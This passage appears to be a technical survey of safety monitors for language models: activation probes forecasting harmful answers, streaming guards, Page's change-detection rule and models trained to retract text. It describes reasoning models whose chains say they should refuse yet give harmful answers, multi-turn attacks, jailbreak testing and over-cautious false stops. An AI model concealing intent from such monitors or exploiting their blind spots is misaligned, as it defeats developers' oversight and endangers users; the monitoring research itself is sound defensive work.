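Chan and colleagues gave each model the 313 harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark, and also tested s1.1-7B on two other benchmarks. They let each model reason up to a fixed number of tokens, then cut the chain of reasoning back one sentence at a time and had the model answer from each shortened version. An automatic judge labelled every answer safe or unsafe. A chain of 33 sentences gave 33 examples, each pairing the first part of the chain with the answer that followed. The StrongReject requests gave 10,263 examples from s1.1-7B.

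The probe reads the last layer's activations at the final token of the latest sentence. Chan and colleagues compressed these activations to 50 numbers, keeping the directions in which they vary most, and fitted a logistic probe to the result. They tested it on requests that weren't in its training data. Every request was harmful, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a harmful topic, as many refusal probes can. It could still learn which harmful requests a model usually refuses.

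Most of the answers were unsafe, which makes plain accuracy misleading, so the study reports F1 for the safe answers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

Precision is the share of answers predicted safe that are safe, and recall is the share of safe answers that the probe finds. Suppose 27 of 100 answers are safe, and the probe predicts that 30 are safe and is right about 20 of them. Precision is 67%, recall is 74% and F1 is 70%. The probe has wrongly predicted that 10 of the 73 unsafe answers are safe.

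The table shows F1 for s1.1-7B with up to 500 tokens of reasoning. The first row gives the score for a monitor that calls every answer safe, calculated from the share of safe answers.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every answer safe | 42.5% | 39.2% | 49.7% |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the chains | 43.6% | 31.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the chain | 52.1% | 50.9% | 55.0% |
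| The benchmark's own harm classifier, reading the chain | 51.8% | 52.0% | 58.7% |
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |

The probe did best on all three benchmarks, but it had thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-4.1-nano had only instructions. In a smaller test that was fairer to the text monitors, seven computer science graduate students, several GPT models and the probe judged the same 60 chains, with at most 100 labelled examples to learn from. The probe again did best. Students who had seen the labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52%, and those who hadn't averaged 57%. In interviews afterwards, some students said they had relied on cues that turned out not to matter, such as the length of the chain.

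The probe's advantage is less certain on the DeepSeek distillations. It had the best F1 on both (56% for the Qwen model and 58% for the Llama one), but F1 depends on the chosen threshold. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds. By that measure, StrongReject's classifier, applied to the chain of thought paragraph by paragraph, beat the probe on the Llama distillation (61% to 54%) and tied it on the Qwen one (53%).

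### How early the forecast works

In those tests, the model answered at the same point in its reasoning where the probe was applied. A useful forecast has to come earlier. After 20 sentences, the probe could predict answers that s1.1-7B gave up to 50 sentences later. Probes trained for a particular distance still had an F1 of 50% to 60% at 50 sentences ahead when applied after 30 to 40 sentences, but only 35% to 40% when applied after five or fewer. The lower range is no better than calling every answer safe, assuming the share of safe answers is similar to the one in the table.

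The chains averaged 239 sentences, so a forecast fifty sentences ahead usually didn't reach the end of the chain. For an answer at sentence 70, the researchers made the model answer less than a third of the way through an average chain. When the probes predicted the answer after the whole chain, F1 rose almost linearly, from about 50% before any reasoning to between 75% and 80% at the end. The trend looked the same whether the limit was 500 tokens or 4,000.

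Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable forecast requires reading about half the chain, which would be 16 sentences under the shorter limit and 120 under the longer one. The fraction read seems to matter more than the number of sentences, and a monitor can't calculate that fraction partway through unless the developer fixes the length of the reasoning in advance.

Probes trained only to predict the immediate answer forecast later answers better than probes trained for each distance. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the early part of the chain largely settles the outcome. The amount of training data could also explain the result, because each chain gives one example per sentence for predicting the immediate answer but only one example for a fixed starting point and distance.

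Some of the probe's errors may be unavoidable, because each label comes from a single answer. If a model would refuse in 70% of runs continued from some point in a chain, even the best possible probe would mispredict about 30% of the answers from that point.

In the DeepSeek distillations, F1 levelled off as the probe read more of the chain. This fits the evidence that those models tend to settle on refusing or complying near the start.

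### Reading every token instead of one

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) applied a probe after every token of the request and the reasoning, and called the resulting series of scores a probe trajectory. They studied seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: DeepSeek's Llama distillation, four Qwen3 models and two Gemma 4 models.

Readings from a single token were too erratic to use, changing by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. They were also poor predictors of a harmful answer. Averaged over the seven models and four kinds of training data, a probe on the last token had an AUROC of 72.0%, compared with 91.3% for a probe on the average of all tokens and 92.5% for one that used max-pooling, which keeps the highest values seen.

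The max-pooled probe was also a larger neural network, so the fairest comparison is between the first two, which used the same kind of classifier. Between those two, pooling still added 19 points. But part of the single-token probe's weakness came from its training data. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained it on the models' own chains instead of on labelled conversations pasted into a template, its average AUROC rose from 70.5% to 85.5%. Chan and colleagues also trained on the models' own chains, which may be why their single-token probe did reasonably well.

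Max-pooling becomes cumulative when the probe updates it after each token. A small neural network φ first turns the activations at each token, h, into 256 numbers, or features. The probe keeps the highest value that each feature has reached so far and takes a weighted sum:

uₜ = max(φ(h₁), …, φ(hₜ)), separately for each feature

sₜ = w·uₜ + b.

It does this at a dozen or more layers, then passes a weighted sum of the layers' scores through σ to get a probability.

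Suppose there is one layer and two features, with w = (3, −2) and b = −1. In a chain about the locked phone, the first feature might respond to signs that the phone belongs to someone else, and the second to a plan to suggest the official recovery process.

| Token | Features | Highest so far | Pooled probability of harm | Probability from this token alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | 35% | 35% |
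| 2 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.8) | 52% | 15% |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.8) | 52% | 25% |

The pooled probability fell at the third token, even though the maxima cannot fall, because the second feature's maximum rose and that feature has a negative weight. At the fourth token no feature exceeded its earlier maximum, so the pooled probability did not change, while the single-token probability did.

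This score rises and falls between 0 and 1 as evidence comes in, but unlike Wald's running total, it isn't a log-likelihood ratio, even after undoing σ. In Wald's test, every concern cue raised the total and every sentence without one lowered it. Under max-pooling, a second cue of the same strength or a sentence without a cue leaves the score unchanged. A longer chain also gives each feature more chances to reach a new high, so the score can drift just because the model has written more. And the network learned its weights from complete texts, so it wasn't trained to make the score after 50 tokens match the odds at that point.

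Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on summaries of the whole trajectory, such as its final value and how far that lies below the peak. This helped most when the probe itself did badly on an unfamiliar collection of prompts. In the 34 of 112 tests where the probe's AUROC was below 70%, the second classifier added 21.7 points on average. Simply reversing the probe's scores could have achieved some of that gain. On one collection, the probe for the smaller Gemma model ranked most pairs backwards, with an AUROC of 30.7%. Reversal would have raised this to 69.3%, compared with 80.2% for the trajectory classifier.

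Forecasts of harm improved gradually as the classifier saw more of the chain, and levelled off after roughly 1,000 tokens. This gradual improvement is consistent with Chan and colleagues' findings. Forecasts of mathematical errors were close to their best after only 5% of the chain.

### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

A probe is most useful when the reasoning text is a misleading guide to the final answer. Chan and colleagues give an example in which s1.1 writes that a request is illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gives harmful instructions. The harm classifiers in their study relied on the assumption that a harmful chain of thought leads to a harmful answer, and their F1 scores were low because in many cases it didn't.

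Chrabąszcz and colleagues counted the more dangerous kind of disagreement, in which the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful. It made up 3% to 12% of responses, depending on the model and prompt set. With each probe's threshold set to flag 5% of safe answers, the max-pooled probe caught 38.4% of 508 such disagreements and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

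Probes that rank answers well overall miss about 60% of the harmful answers that a reader of the chain would also miss. Given 800 safe answers and 50 harmful ones that follow safe-looking reasoning, the probe would catch about 20 of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 40 of the safe ones.

Some of these disagreements are matters of judgement. In one published example, a user wants ideas for prank-calling a friend. The model reasons that the pranks must be harmless, then suggests pretending to be a stranded hiker who needs help. An automatic classifier labelled the reasoning safe and the answer harmful, but the model may have treated the prank as harmless, in which case there was no hidden intention for a probe to find.

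### When each property becomes decodable

Probes can detect that a request is harmful by the time the model has read it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained probes on eight chat models and got an AUROC of at least 99.8% at the request's last token. The AUROC fell to between 83% and 96% on requests from new sources, so the near-perfect figure partly depends on testing with requests from familiar sources. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a usable signal before Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, writes any reasoning.

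Detecting that a request is harmful does little to predict whether the model will refuse it. Cao and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on ordinary, harmless data, which made many of them refuse less. One version complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, yet the original probe, unchanged, still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

Probes can decode an intention to refuse slightly later, just before the model starts to write. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used activations to predict whether a small Llama chat model would refuse, and reached an AUROC of 94.2% on requests that didn't appear in training. A strong baseline that used only the text reached 90.7%, so the activations added a little information beyond the wording. In reasoning models, Ri and colleagues found a similar signal at the first token of the chain of thought.

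The harmfulness of the answer is the hardest of these to forecast. The signal is weak at the start of the chain of thought and strengthens as the model reasons.

| What the probe predicts | Where it reads | How early it works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (Cao and colleagues, chat models) | Last token of the request | Before the model writes anything | AUROC at least 99.8%, or 83–96% on new sources |
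| Intention to refuse (Gao, chat model) | Just before the answer | Before the model writes anything | AUROC 94.2% |
| Intention to refuse (Ri and colleagues, reasoning models) | First token of the chain | At the start of the reasoning | AUROC 84–95% |
| Harmful answer (Chan and colleagues, reasoning models) | Last token of each sentence | Weakly at the start, reliably from about halfway | F1 rises from 50% to 75–80% |
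| Harmful answer (Chrabąszcz and colleagues, reasoning models) | All tokens so far | Improves over roughly the first 1,000 tokens | AUROC 92.5% with the whole chain |

Different prompts probably explain most of the apparent conflict between the third and fourth rows, where refusal is predictable from the first token in one and only after half the chain in the other. Ri and colleagues tested harmful and harmless requests together, so a probe that detected harmful topics would already predict many refusals. Chan and colleagues used only harmful requests, where the topic helps much less. Forecasting refusal early is therefore easy across ordinary traffic but hard among requests where the model might either refuse or comply.

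Yin and colleagues call the late drop in the refusal score the refusal cliff. The table omits this score because its high values during reasoning may reflect the topic rather than an intention to refuse.

### From small open models to frontier ones

All the models in these two forecasting studies have at most 32 billion parameters, and within that range size makes no consistent difference. In the Qwen3 family, the max-pooled probe's AUROC was 96.6% at 4 billion parameters and 95.6% at 32 billion. The s1.1 results are hard to compare across sizes because the larger model gave safe answers more often. F1 was 69.1% at 7 billion parameters and 75.1% at 32 billion, but calling every answer safe would have scored 42.5% and 62%, respectively.

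Differences in training are a bigger obstacle to generalising these results to frontier models than differences in size. Chan and colleagues chose models that had been fine-tuned for reasoning without further safety training, which they list as a limitation. Frontier models usually get a lot of safety training, some of it on how to reason about harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B, which had such training, can settle on refusal later than the DeepSeek distillations do. A probe might therefore need more of the chain of thought in a frontier model, or less if the model recognises most violations immediately. Harmful answers should also be much rarer, leaving fewer examples for training the probe.

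Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are direct evidence that probes can detect harmful requests in a frontier model. Activations in frontier models probably also carry some information about the coming answer. Results from the small open models don't establish how early that information appears in frontier models or how many harmful answers a probe would catch.

### What a stopping rule needs from a probe

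As with the quiz questions, a stopping rule needs calibrated scores, which match how often the predicted outcome occurs. A probe can have a high AUROC without being calibrated, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, and dividing every score by ten doesn't change the ranking. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a probe that always predicts the overall rate can be perfectly calibrated without telling any cases apart, so calibration alone doesn't make a probe useful. Neither forecasting study reports how well its probes are calibrated, and Chan and colleagues leave improving calibration to future work.

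To use a probe in Wald's test, a developer has to convert its probability into a likelihood ratio. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this with Bayes' rule, in a method for catching AI agents that are about to fail. For harmful answers it becomes

likelihood ratio = p/(1 − p) × (1 − π)/π,

where p is the probe's probability and π is the share of harmful answers in its training data. If 73% of the training answers were harmful, a calibrated score of 90% gives a ratio of 9 × 0.27/0.73, or about 3.3. Its logarithm is 1.2, well short of the bound of 4.55 in the earlier refusal example. If only one answer in 1,000 is harmful in actual use, the same evidence puts the chance of harm at about 0.3%.

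The probe also has to be calibrated at each point in the chain. A probe that is right on average over all tokens can still be overconfident at the moments a stopping rule selects, when its score crosses a threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore train a separate classifier for every step, using all the scores up to that step. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids this overconfidence in a related problem, checking the claims in a text one after another, by requiring each score to be calibrated given all the earlier scores.

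Reading a probe repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, even when each reading is accurate. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per reading becomes 40% over ten independent readings and 64% over 20. Readings along one chain of thought are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer can't calculate it from the single-reading rate alone.

The usual solution is to calibrate on whole chains. The developer collects chains that ended in safe answers, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold so that few of these maximums exceed it. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of safe chains will raise an alarm, the developer needs at least 59 independent safe chains, even with the threshold set at the highest score in the sample. If 5% of safe chains exceed a threshold, the probability that 58 of them chosen independently all stay below it is 0.95⁵⁸,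 or 5.1%, which is slightly too high. With 59, the probability is 4.8%. Fifty-nine sentences from one chain wouldn't be enough, because they aren't independent.

This limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the probe catches anything. In one of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. The probe had an AUROC of 92.2%, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Another probe on the same task raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases at a threshold meant to allow 10%, because the calibration cases differed from the test cases. A developer would therefore need calibration chains that resemble real traffic, including ambiguous requests.

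A full sequential test may not be necessary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared a single calibrated threshold with Sadhuka and colleagues' method. On mathematical reasoning, the threshold flagged wrong solutions after about half the text, while the sequential tests caught more of them but later. Sadhuka and colleagues had found their test quicker than a threshold, so neither approach is reliably faster. The quality of the score made a larger difference. Monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset when they used a classifier trained to spot harm token by token, but fewer than 80% in another when they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

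Even a well-calibrated forecast gives the probability that the model will answer harmfully, but the Bayesian version of Wald's test uses the probability that the request is harmful. A developer can reasonably use the forecast to interrupt reasoning that is heading towards an explanation of how to read a sleeping partner's messages. It is riskier to end the reasoning early because a refusal is forecast, since even with an accurate forecast the developer could cut off reasoning that would have corrected a mistaken refusal.

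## Guards that stop an answer midway and models that retract one

A model that has started to help can still refuse. Separate software can check the answer as the model writes it and stop it midway, or the model itself can detect the problem and withdraw what it has written.

*FreoStream* (2026) defines a streaming guard as a classifier that takes the request and the answer so far, judges whether the latest token is safe, and either lets the model continue or blocks it. Checking only the finished answer is easier, but then the user either waits for all of it or reads it before the check is done. Besides the usual misses and false alarms, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists two errors specific to streaming. A guard can stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one after the user has seen the harmful part.

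### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers of both kinds to train two classifiers. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer after every token.

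The answer classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, given only the part written so far:

pₜ = P(full answer is harmful | first t tokens).

The software ends the answer as soon as pₜ passes a threshold and can't undo the stop, so one high score ends the answer even if later scores would have been low. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on the highest score so far instead of on each token's score separately, and found this worked better.

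In automated tests, a version aimed at chemical weapons blocked over 95% of attempts to get around the model's safeguards, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

### A cheap probe backed by a classifier

Anthropic's next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needed far less compute. The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. This caught more but used 50% more compute. They then put a linear probe in front of the new classifier. The probe reads activations from every layer of the guarded model. They estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters, compared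 with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A probe's score can jump from one token to the next, so during training they averaged it over the latest 16 tokens, before applying σ:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16.

Suppose harmless text scores −2 per token and one odd word scores 8. On its own, that word would put the probability of harm above 99.9%, but averaging brings z̄ₜ to about −1.4 and the probability to 20%. Averaging also delays detection. If the answer turns harmful and every token from then on scores 4, the average stays below zero until the sixth harmful token. In deployment, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number.

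The training also gives most weight to the tokens where the probe assigns the highest harm scores. Two answers can share a harmless opening before one turns harmful. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to score that opening at 50%. With the weighting, it can score the opening as harmless and raise the score later if harm appears. The 2026 probe therefore comes closer to detecting harm that has already appeared, while the 2025 classifier forecasts it.

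When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

False alarms from the probe are tolerable, even in large numbers, because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

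| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (older design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own figure for the older design is 0.073%. By that figure, refusals fell by about a third, and two of the intermediate designs refused less. The main gain is that the new design uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier.

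The final system may also be harder to defeat. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. But if the two systems were equally weak, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

### Detecting harm or forecasting it

Guards that read only the text can work with any model, including one whose activations are inaccessible. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Streaming Content Monitor, which counts harmful tokens and stops the answer when the count reaches k. Its training labels came from a language model that marked harmful sentences, and the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences counted as harmful tokens. As k rises from 1 to 10, the share of stopped answers that are harmful rises from about 84% to 98%,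 while the share of harmful answers caught falls from 99% to 91%.

Training a monitor on unfinished answers makes it stop far fewer harmless answers. The 7-billion-parameter monitor, trained this way, stopped 2.3% of them. A classifier of the same size that Li and colleagues trained on complete answers stopped 36.8% when they ran it on partial ones.

A guard that forecasts whether an answer will become harmful can in principle stop it sooner. If an answer about the locked phone begins "Wait until your partner is asleep, then", it hasn't yet explained anything, but few of its likely continuations are harmless. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to make this kind of forecast. They created its training targets by resampling the answer instead of the chain of thought. For each partial answer, four language models wrote four continuations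 each, and a safety classifier scored all 16. The training target was the average score, so a partial answer with 12 clearly harmful continuations and four harmless ones would get 0.75.

Of 813 harmful answers, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence, stopped 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which detects the point where an answer becomes unsafe, stopped 89.9% that early, stopped 2.2% later and missed 7.9%. Both stopped about 4.5% of harmless answers on a test with alarming vocabulary. StreamGuard's advantage came from missing fewer harmful answers, since it stopped about as many late.

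The test also left little to forecast, because the harmful sentence was the first one in 91% of the answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* points out that when harmful answers are harmful from the start, a guard can score well by judging only the request. The same doubt applies to *PGuard* (2026), which reports that 86.3% of the harmful answers its guard detected were flagged within the first 10% of the text. The case for forecasting over detection is therefore still weak.

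Forecasting can also make a guard too cautious. When Kavumba and colleagues used the worst of the 16 continuations as the target instead of the average, StreamGuard stopped 95.1% of harmful answers on time, but false stops rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences, on the grounds that single tokens carry too little meaning. A buffer between the model and the user holds each sentence until the guard has checked it, while the model writes the next one. A check takes 36 milliseconds on average, and a typical ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write at 160 tokens per second, so every check but the last adds almost no delay. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to an average answer.

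| Guard | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers stopped | Text written before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | 97.2% | 2.3% | 18% of the answer on average |
| StreamGuard | 95.1% | 4.5% | No further than the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases |
| SentGuard | 90.5% within two sentences | 7.4% | 5% to 27% of the answer, depending on the test |

The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the guards. The false-stop rates also don't apply to ordinary use, because several of the tests include harmless answers chosen to look harmful.

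### Page's rule for detecting a change

The Streaming Content Monitor's count never goes down, so if the monitor occasionally mistakes a harmless token for a harmful one, a long enough harmless answer will reach k. The running total in Wald's test can go down, so a harmless start to a conversation can lower it and make later harm harder to detect.

Wald's test assumes that the evidence comes from the same source throughout, but a conversation can start with how face recognition works and arrive, ten turns later, at whether it works on someone who is asleep. In the earlier example, a concern cue appeared with probability 0.6 if the request was harmful and 0.2 if it was benign. If those rates apply to each turn of a conversation, ten turns without a cue bring the total to −6.9. The test would have stopped at the fifth turn and accepted the conversation as benign. Even if it had kept going,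 it would then need 11 cues in a row to reach the upper bound of 4.55.

Statisticians call this problem change detection. The evidence follows one distribution until some unknown moment and another afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change, with few false alarms before it. E. S. Page published the standard method, the cumulative sum, in 1954.

Suppose the conversation turned harmful at turn k. The turns before k are equally probable whether or not a change came later, so they cancel out of the comparison. The log-likelihood ratio for a change at turn k, against no change at all, is zₖ + … + zₜ. Since k is unknown, Page's rule uses the starting point that gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative:

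Sₜ = max(0, largest value of zₖ + … + zₜ over all k up to t).

There is no need to recalculate every sum at each turn. A new observation adds zₜ to all the sums that started earlier, and the best of those, or zero, was Sₜ₋₁. A change that starts at the current turn has only zₜ, which is the same as adding zₜ to zero. So

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ).

The rule raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold A. Here are five turns with A = 2.5.

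| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern cue? | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| zₜ | −0.69 | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.69 | 1.10 |
| Page's total, Sₜ | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 2.60 |
| Wald's running total | −0.69 | 0.41 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 1.91 |

Page's rule raises an alarm at the fifth turn. If ten harmless turns without a cue had come first, Page's total would be the same, while Wald's would end at −5.0.

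Wald's inequalities also limit false alarms. Each time Page's total leaves zero, it either returns to zero or reaches A, which makes each attempt a Wald test with bounds at 0 and A. In a harmless conversation, an attempt reaches A with probability at most e^(−A), so a false alarm takes at least e^A attempts on average. Each attempt lasts at least one turn, so with A = 2.5 the average wait for a false alarm is at least 12 turns. With these cue rates, the actual average is about 65 turns. If the conversation turns harmful while the total is at zero, the rule takes about six turns to raise the alarm.

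Raising the threshold by 1.10, the value of one cue, roughly triples the time between false alarms and adds about three turns to the delay. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay. Like the optimality proof for Wald's test, his proof assumes independent observations with known distributions.

### An alarm before the model complies

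*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied Page's rule to conversations that lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. Before each reply, the system reads the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and converts them into a risk score. It takes the log-odds of that score, subtracts the average log-odds for harmless conversations, and adds the result to a total that can't fall below zero.

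If the total is high but below the threshold, a small network simulates how the model's internal state would change over the next three turns. It runs eight simulations in which the user continues as attackers do and eight in which the user continues innocently. A large gap between the two sets also triggers an alarm.

On three benchmarks, the alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with false alarms in 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five guards that judged each turn separately raised the alarm an average of 0.07 to 0.89 turns after the model had complied. The table shows the results on the main benchmark when Yan and colleagues removed parts of the system.

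| Version | Turns of warning | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without the cumulative sum | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without the simulated futures | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |

The cumulative sum reduces false alarms but makes the system slower and less sensitive. Much of the early warning comes from the simulations.

In Page's rule, harmless evidence lowers the total on average. The system instead subtracts the average for harmless turns, so a harmless turn is about as likely to raise the total as to lower it, depending on the shape of the distribution. Because the total can't fall below zero, it tends to rise as a conversation continues, even when every turn is harmless. This could matter in long conversations, but those on the main benchmark averaged only about five turns, too few for the effect to show.

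Yan and colleagues matched each attack with a harmless conversation on the same topic, so the detector can't rely on topic alone. But GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations and a different system produced the attacks, so differences in style may still have helped the detector tell them apart.

### Models that retract their own text

A language model can't delete a token it has written, but the software that delivers its answer can hide that token from the user. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a special reset token when an answer was becoming unsafe. The software shows the user only the text after the reset token. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer second attempt.

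This training reduced the rate of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful prompts from 5.3% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.6% to 6.1% for Gemma-2-2B. (The abstract gives Llama's starting rate as 6.1%, which doesn't match the results table.) Showing the models examples of resets had little effect, and the Llama model reset on only 0.2% of the prompts afterward. Training that rewarded appropriate resets over inappropriate ones raised that rate to 49.9%.

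That is far more often than the original model gave unsafe answers, so many of the resets were probably needless. However, a model that can start again may also begin badly more often. On these prompts, the first useful word reached the user about a second later on average, and throughput fell by 12%. Making the reset token slightly less probable removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

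A full reset is wasteful if a long answer goes wrong in one sentence. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, trained models to give a command to go back by a chosen number of tokens. The software deletes that many tokens from the output, and the model continues from there. The model first learns from good answers with a harmful passage inserted, and then practises on its own answers while another language model judges them. The rewards are:

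- 1 for a safe answer without a retraction
- −1 for a harmful answer without a retraction
- 1 for a necessary retraction followed by a safe and useful continuation
- −0.2 for a necessary retraction followed by a poor continuation
- −0.5 for an unnecessary retraction

With these numbers, retracting is better when the latest passage is more than about 43% likely to be harmful, assuming that the rest of the answer is safe and any repair succeeds. If q is the probability that the passage is harmful, carrying on earns 1 − 2q on average and retracting earns q − 0.5(1 − q), and the two are equal at q = 3/7. If only half of the repairs succeed, the threshold rises to about 52%.

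Across five Gemma and Llama models, the rate of harmful answers to a set of harmful requests fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. In a test on one model, the rate was 1% with retraction, 7% when the model couldn't retract in the middle of an answer and 18% when it couldn't retract at all. The rate for an ordinary version of that model was 24%, so most of the improvement came from correcting mistakes and the rest from making fewer. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but those tests contain few requests that a cautious model would wrongly refuse.

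### Text and actions that no one can take back

Retraction works fully only on text the user hasn't seen, so Sel and colleagues use a small buffer to hold back the most recent tokens. If the buffer holds 20 tokens and the model retracts 50, the user may already have read 30 of them. Deleting those from the screen may still be worthwhile, but the user could have copied them or already learned something harmful from them, such as how to unlock a partner's phone.

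The rewards above ignore this difference. An answer that goes wrong and then recovers earns 1, the same as an answer that never goes wrong. That makes sense if a buffer hides the mistake from the user, but without a buffer, the model has no incentive to avoid harmful text that the user will see briefly.

A larger buffer gives the guard or the model more time to catch a mistake, but the user waits longer for the first words. A hidden chain of thought is in effect a very large buffer, since the model can abandon a plan to help at any point without having revealed anything. Buffers also have to work as designed. During tests of the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers, a flaw in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues found that this flaw explained what had first looked like a successful attack.

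Actions are even harder to correct than text. If a model with tools has sent a message from the partner's phone or deleted the photographs on it, removing the text of the command does not undo the action. The software would have to hold the command until a check is complete, as SentGuard's buffer holds a sentence. Some actions, such as moving a file, are easy to reverse and may not need the delay.

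## When to commit and when to keep thinking

Holding a command until a check is complete adds delay in exchange for safety, and so does every extra sentence of reasoning. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what new information the extra time provides and what can still change.

| Case | What serves as evidence | When it is readable | When the outcome is fixed | Can it be reversed? | What delay costs |
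|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspector | Test results | After each item | When the running total reaches a bound | Not within the test | One more item to test |
| Viewer judging dots | Motion on the screen | While the dots move (recordings from monkeys) | Often before the response | Yes with a hand movement, rarely with an eye movement | Time and missed rewards |
| Chat model | The request | Harm by the end of the request, refusal just before the reply | Usually at the first word | Only with special training or outside software | Nothing, since the reply starts at once |
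| DeepSeek distillations | The request and the model's own text | Partly at the first token of reasoning | Often within a sentence or two, on prompts with divided outcomes | Yes, if software inserts a safety reminder | Computing, the user's time and a chance of reasoning into compliance |
| GPT-OSS-20B | The request and the model's own text | Mostly at the first token of reasoning | Early on most prompts, gradually on a minority | Yes, with supplied arguments, in small tests | Computing, the user's time and more refusals of harmless requests |
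| Streaming guard | The answer so far | After each token or sentence | When the score passes a threshold | Usually not | The user may read harmful text |

The inspector and the viewer keep receiving new facts while they wait. A reasoning model receives no new facts, so waiting helps only if the text it generates identifies something in the request that it had missed.

### What another check is worth

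Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed a way to put these considerations on one scale in 1991. As Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, summarise the rule, an agent keeps thinking while the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the cost of the time. The value of a computation is therefore

value = expected cost of deciding now − expected cost of deciding afterwards − cost of the computation.

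Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a phone request being harmful. Complying with a harmful request carries a loss of 10, and refusing a harmless one carries a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 for complying and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for refusing, so a model that has to decide now should refuse.

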